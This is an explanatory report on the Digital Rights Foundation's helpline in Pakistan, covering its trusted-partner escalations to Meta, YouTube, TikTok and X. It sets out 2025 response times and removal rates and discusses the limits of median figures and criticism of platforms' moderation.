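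The staff would explain the slang, send screenshots and Instagram's refusal, and describe the danger to Hina as precisely as they could. In the same comment, DRF relays a caller's account of an actor whose brother knew that pictures of her were fake but said he would kill her if anyone else saw them. A reviewer abroad might not guess that a picture could put a woman in such danger. At a meeting in Barcelona in December 2025, DRF's analysts showed other feminist helplines how to make checklists for drafting these requests, according to *DRF Annual Report 2025* (Jawad, 2026).

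Internews found in 2023 that Meta accepted partners' reports only from a limited number of approved email addresses, and that messages from other addresses did not bounce back. If Hina's caseworker had just joined the Helpline and her address was not yet approved, she might have believed she had reported the post when Meta had never registered her report.

If Instagram refused, or removed the post but left copies up, the staff would write again with more context. They also sometimes take up cases that a channel does not officially cover, especially account recovery on platforms with strict criteria. For these, they send proof that the person's own reports failed and a record of the harm that followed.

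### Which platforms recognise DRF

The evidence is strongest for Meta. PhoneWorld's *Meta introduces special initiatives for online safety of women in Pakistan* calls DRF "Meta's partner organisation in Pakistan", although the story is about an image-blocking service. DRF uses Meta's term, "Trusted Partner", for its own channels. In September 2025, DRF and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh co-hosted a session on Meta's changing moderation and the role of trusted-partner escalations. DRF is therefore very probably a member of Meta's programme, but no public confirmation from Meta has been found. According to Internews, Meta keeps its list of partners private for security reasons, which is sensible because some partners report extremists or work under hostile governments.

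DRF's status with other platforms is less clear. Its project description on the ITU website mentions "established channels" with social media platforms, and its announcement of the Helpline's relaunch in late 2025, carried by The Truth International, refers to Trusted Partner channels with "major" platforms. Neither names the platforms. YouTube has called its scheme the Priority Flagger programme and TikTok has called its scheme the Community Partner Channel, but no source says DRF belongs to either. DRF's figures show that it sent cases to TikTok, YouTube and X and received answers, but a company could answer without having admitted DRF to a formal programme.

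### The 2025 results

Meta's platforms received 133 of the 221 escalations. Of these, 60 concerned Facebook, 52 Instagram and 4 WhatsApp, and 17 concerned links posted across several Meta platforms. The remaining 88 went to TikTok, YouTube, X, Gmail and other websites.

| Platform | Average response (days) | Median response (days) |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TikTok | 1.6 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 2 |
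| YouTube | 2.4 | 3 |
| Facebook | 5.4 | 3 |
| Instagram | 6.1 | 3 |
| Gmail | 30 | 30 |

Some of these averages are based on very few cases. If one of the four WhatsApp replies had taken 30 days, the average would have been almost nine days. X also appears to have received only a few requests, so its two-day average is a poor predictor of how quickly it would answer the next one.

WhatsApp featured in 1,012 of the Helpline's cases in 2025, about a third of the total, but accounted for only four escalations. WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so its moderators cannot simply look up a threat as they could a public post. Sarwar and colleagues add that pictures set to disappear after one viewing often leave the victim without evidence. Escalation works best for content that a reviewer can see, but much of the abuse reported to the Helpline happens in private.

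DRF's chart of outcomes appears to show that Facebook fully resolved 51 of its 60 cases (85 per cent) and Instagram 43 of its 52 (83 per cent). WhatsApp resolved all four. TikTok resolved most of its cases, but the chart is too unclear to give a reliable rate for TikTok or YouTube.

The rates for Facebook and Instagram are close to those of similar services in Europe. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, reports that platforms took down 83 per cent of the content its Report Harmful Content service escalated in 2025. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, gives a removal rate of over 85 per cent for illegal content that digiQ, a Slovak group, flagged through expert channels. The comparison is rough because DRF also counts recovered accounts, and because its staff choose which cases to escalate and may pick the clearest violations, which would raise the success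 rate.

Expert channels can save a lot of time. When digiQ reported illegal content on Facebook as an ordinary user, the median wait for a decision was 41 days. Europe has stronger moderation laws than Pakistan, so Hina could not rely on getting a faster decision by reporting on her own.

### YouTube's refusals

YouTube usually answered DRF within days, but a high proportion of its answers were refusals, which improve a platform's response time without helping the victim. Sarwar and colleagues write that the Helpline followed up repeatedly, explained the context and pointed out breaches of local law. YouTube typically sent a standard reply that the content did not violate its guidelines, without explaining how it had weighed the context.

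DRF believes that its requests were in line with YouTube's rules. Nobody can check this without seeing the videos, but outside research gives the complaint some support. *Rights without reach* (2025), a test by the German organisation HateAid of how platforms handle illegal content under European law, also found the lowest removal rates at YouTube and high rates at X.

YouTube has good reason to be wary of arguments from Pakistani law. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Submission to OHCHR*, written for the United Nations human rights office, describes how an Islamabad court ordered the blocking of 27 YouTube channels for "anti-state" content at the NCCIA's request. Journalists and commentators reportedly ran several of them. The submission also objects to the use of Pakistan's criminal defamation law against critics of the state. If YouTube removed whatever broke local law, the government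 would benefit far more often than Hina would. DRF's better argument is that YouTube should explain how it applied its own rules to a particular video, which would help a victim without giving the state a new way to get content removed.

### Why DRF distrusts the median

Platforms usually measure their service to partners by the median response time, the middle value when all the times are sorted. DRF publishes medians so that its figures can be compared with the platforms', but objects that medians hide the worst cases. Suppose a platform answers nine requests in 3 days each and a tenth in 33. The median is 3 days and the average is 6, close to what DRF recorded for Instagram. If the tenth answer took 90 days, the average would rise to 11.7, but the median would still be 3.

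DRF is right about this. It matters because, by DRF's own records, some of its 2025 cases took 28 to 90 days or longer.

The average has a weakness too, since it cannot show whether one person waited a month or several people waited a week. More useful figures would be the share of cases still open after a week and after a month, and the longest wait. Meta has published one figure of this kind, reporting that it resolved 81 per cent of partners' cases worldwide within five days in the second quarter of 2024, but it does not say how long the other 19 per cent took.

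Meta's worldwide median for that quarter was under a day, compared with DRF's three days on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. DRF may have waited longer than most partners, but the periods differ and the two organisations may start timing at different points. Meta also reports results for Asia as a single region, from the Middle East to Japan, so its figures don't show results for Pakistan alone.

### Earlier years and Twitter

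It is not clear whether the channels have improved. The Helpline received 2,695 new cases in 2022, according to Dawn, and 2,473 in 2023, according to DRF's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The number rose to 3,171 in 2024, according to DRF's *Digital Security Helpline 2024*, and then fell slightly to 3,012 in 2025. These summaries do not show how many cases DRF escalated or what the platforms did with them.

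The lack of comparable figures matters especially for Twitter, which promised to keep its regional contacts when it dissolved its council in December 2022. Figures from before and after that month could have shown whether the mass layoffs slowed its replies to DRF. The nearest thing to evidence is a press release about the Helpline's work in 2023. Digital Rights Foundation (2023) wrote that platforms had responded to an organised hate campaign against transgender people in the same way as the year before, but it did not single out Twitter. The 2025 figures do show that X still replies to DRF.

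### The Internews review and what has changed

Partners elsewhere share DRF's complaints about long waits. For its 2023 review of Meta's programme, Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, gathered evidence from 24 of the 465 partners through interviews, surveys and informal discussions. Almost all those it interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one reply. Two had stopped sending reports because Meta answered so slowly or not at all. After the Russian invasion, partners in Ukraine typically heard back within 72 hours, while those in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months during the war in Tigray. Partners who knew someone at Meta often wrote to that person directly and got much better service.

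Meta objected that the sample was small and did not give "a full or accurate picture of the program", according to Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit*. Twenty-four partners are too few to establish a typical waiting time, and Internews, itself a dissatisfied partner, chose them from its own contacts. But Internews had asked Meta to tell all its partners about the review, and Meta declined. Meta also refused to provide its average response times, which it could have used to answer the criticism.

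Meta began publishing figures after a case from Haiti. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member, with calls to lynch him. A trusted partner reported the video 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. In December 2023, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to trusted partners.

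The programme's partners reported over 49,200 pieces of content in the second quarter of 2024, up from 11,800 two years earlier, and the share of cases resolved within five days rose from 69 to 81 per cent. Meta credits training, new tools and simpler procedures.

The same figures also support DRF's objection to medians. Meta gives a median of 1.02 days for the second quarter of 2022. Internews sent Meta a report about hate speech and incitement against LGBT people on 21 June that year and received a reply 232 days later. Both can be true because almost a third of cases that quarter took longer than five days. Very long waits may have become rarer by 2025, but DRF's 90-day cases show that they had not ended.

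### Who does the work

Sarwar and colleagues argue that responsibility for getting abuse removed "should not rest only on civil society actors". When a platform misjudges a report like Hina's, DRF has to explain the error, and each exchange prolongs her wait. According to Internews, Meta does not pay its partners for this work. The Helpline is free, so DRF has to fund salaries from other sources, and its funders in effect pay for some of Meta's moderation.

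The work is also hard on the staff. An analyst with about five years' experience at a helpline told DRF that difficult cases affected her strongly and that she had little time to recover between them. "I feel helpless that I couldn't do more," she said. She also felt well supported by her colleagues. One person's answers cannot represent a whole team, but they describe a strain that response times don't measure.

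Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023) presents the programme as a way to work more closely with local organisations and improve their ability to monitor social media. This is partly true, because DRF gets a hearing that Hina could not get alone. Meta can also find dangerous posts without a partner's help. According to DRF's submission to the United Nations, one of Meta's internal systems flagged a post before Pakistan's 2024 election that accused someone of blasphemy, and policy specialists removed it because of the danger to the accused.

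A company that relies on outsiders for such knowledge could reasonably pay for their time. But payment might make DRF less willing to criticise Meta, and users less willing to trust DRF. Meta could avoid that problem by employing more reviewers who understand Pakistan, so that fewer cases need escalating.

### DRF's other links with Meta

DRF is also a partner in StopNCII, a service that helps people stop others from sharing their intimate images. Meta launched it with Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline and later added an Urdu version. A woman selects the picture on her phone, which turns it into a numerical code called a hash. Platforms receive only the hash, not the picture, and can use it to recognise and block copies. This could help with some of the 150 cases of non-consensual intimate imagery that DRF's Helpline recorded in 2025. It would not help Hina, because her wedding photograph is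 not intimate.

DRF has also filed comments with the Oversight Board, as any member of the public may. It lists comments on a video of Armenian prisoners of war and on another case from 2023, and one on how Meta disables accounts. Its February 2026 comment concerned an AI-generated sexualised video of a woman, which Meta had restricted to adults on Instagram instead of removing. DRF argued that an age limit does nothing for a woman whose family and neighbours are adults. It asked for faster human review and for "priority escalation channels" for trusted partners.

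Dad has sat on the Board throughout this period, which raises a fair question about independence. Under the Board's charter, members must not have actual or perceived conflicts of interest that could compromise their judgement. It is not known whether Dad recuses herself when DRF has commented on a case. No source alleges that she has favoured DRF or that Meta has rewarded DRF for her service.

The Board has ruled against DRF's advice. In 2023 a news channel posted a video on Facebook in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including soldiers, should be hanged for the country to heal. DRF asked for the video to be removed as incitement to violence. The Board upheld Meta's decision to leave it up, because the channel had shared the speech to inform the public.
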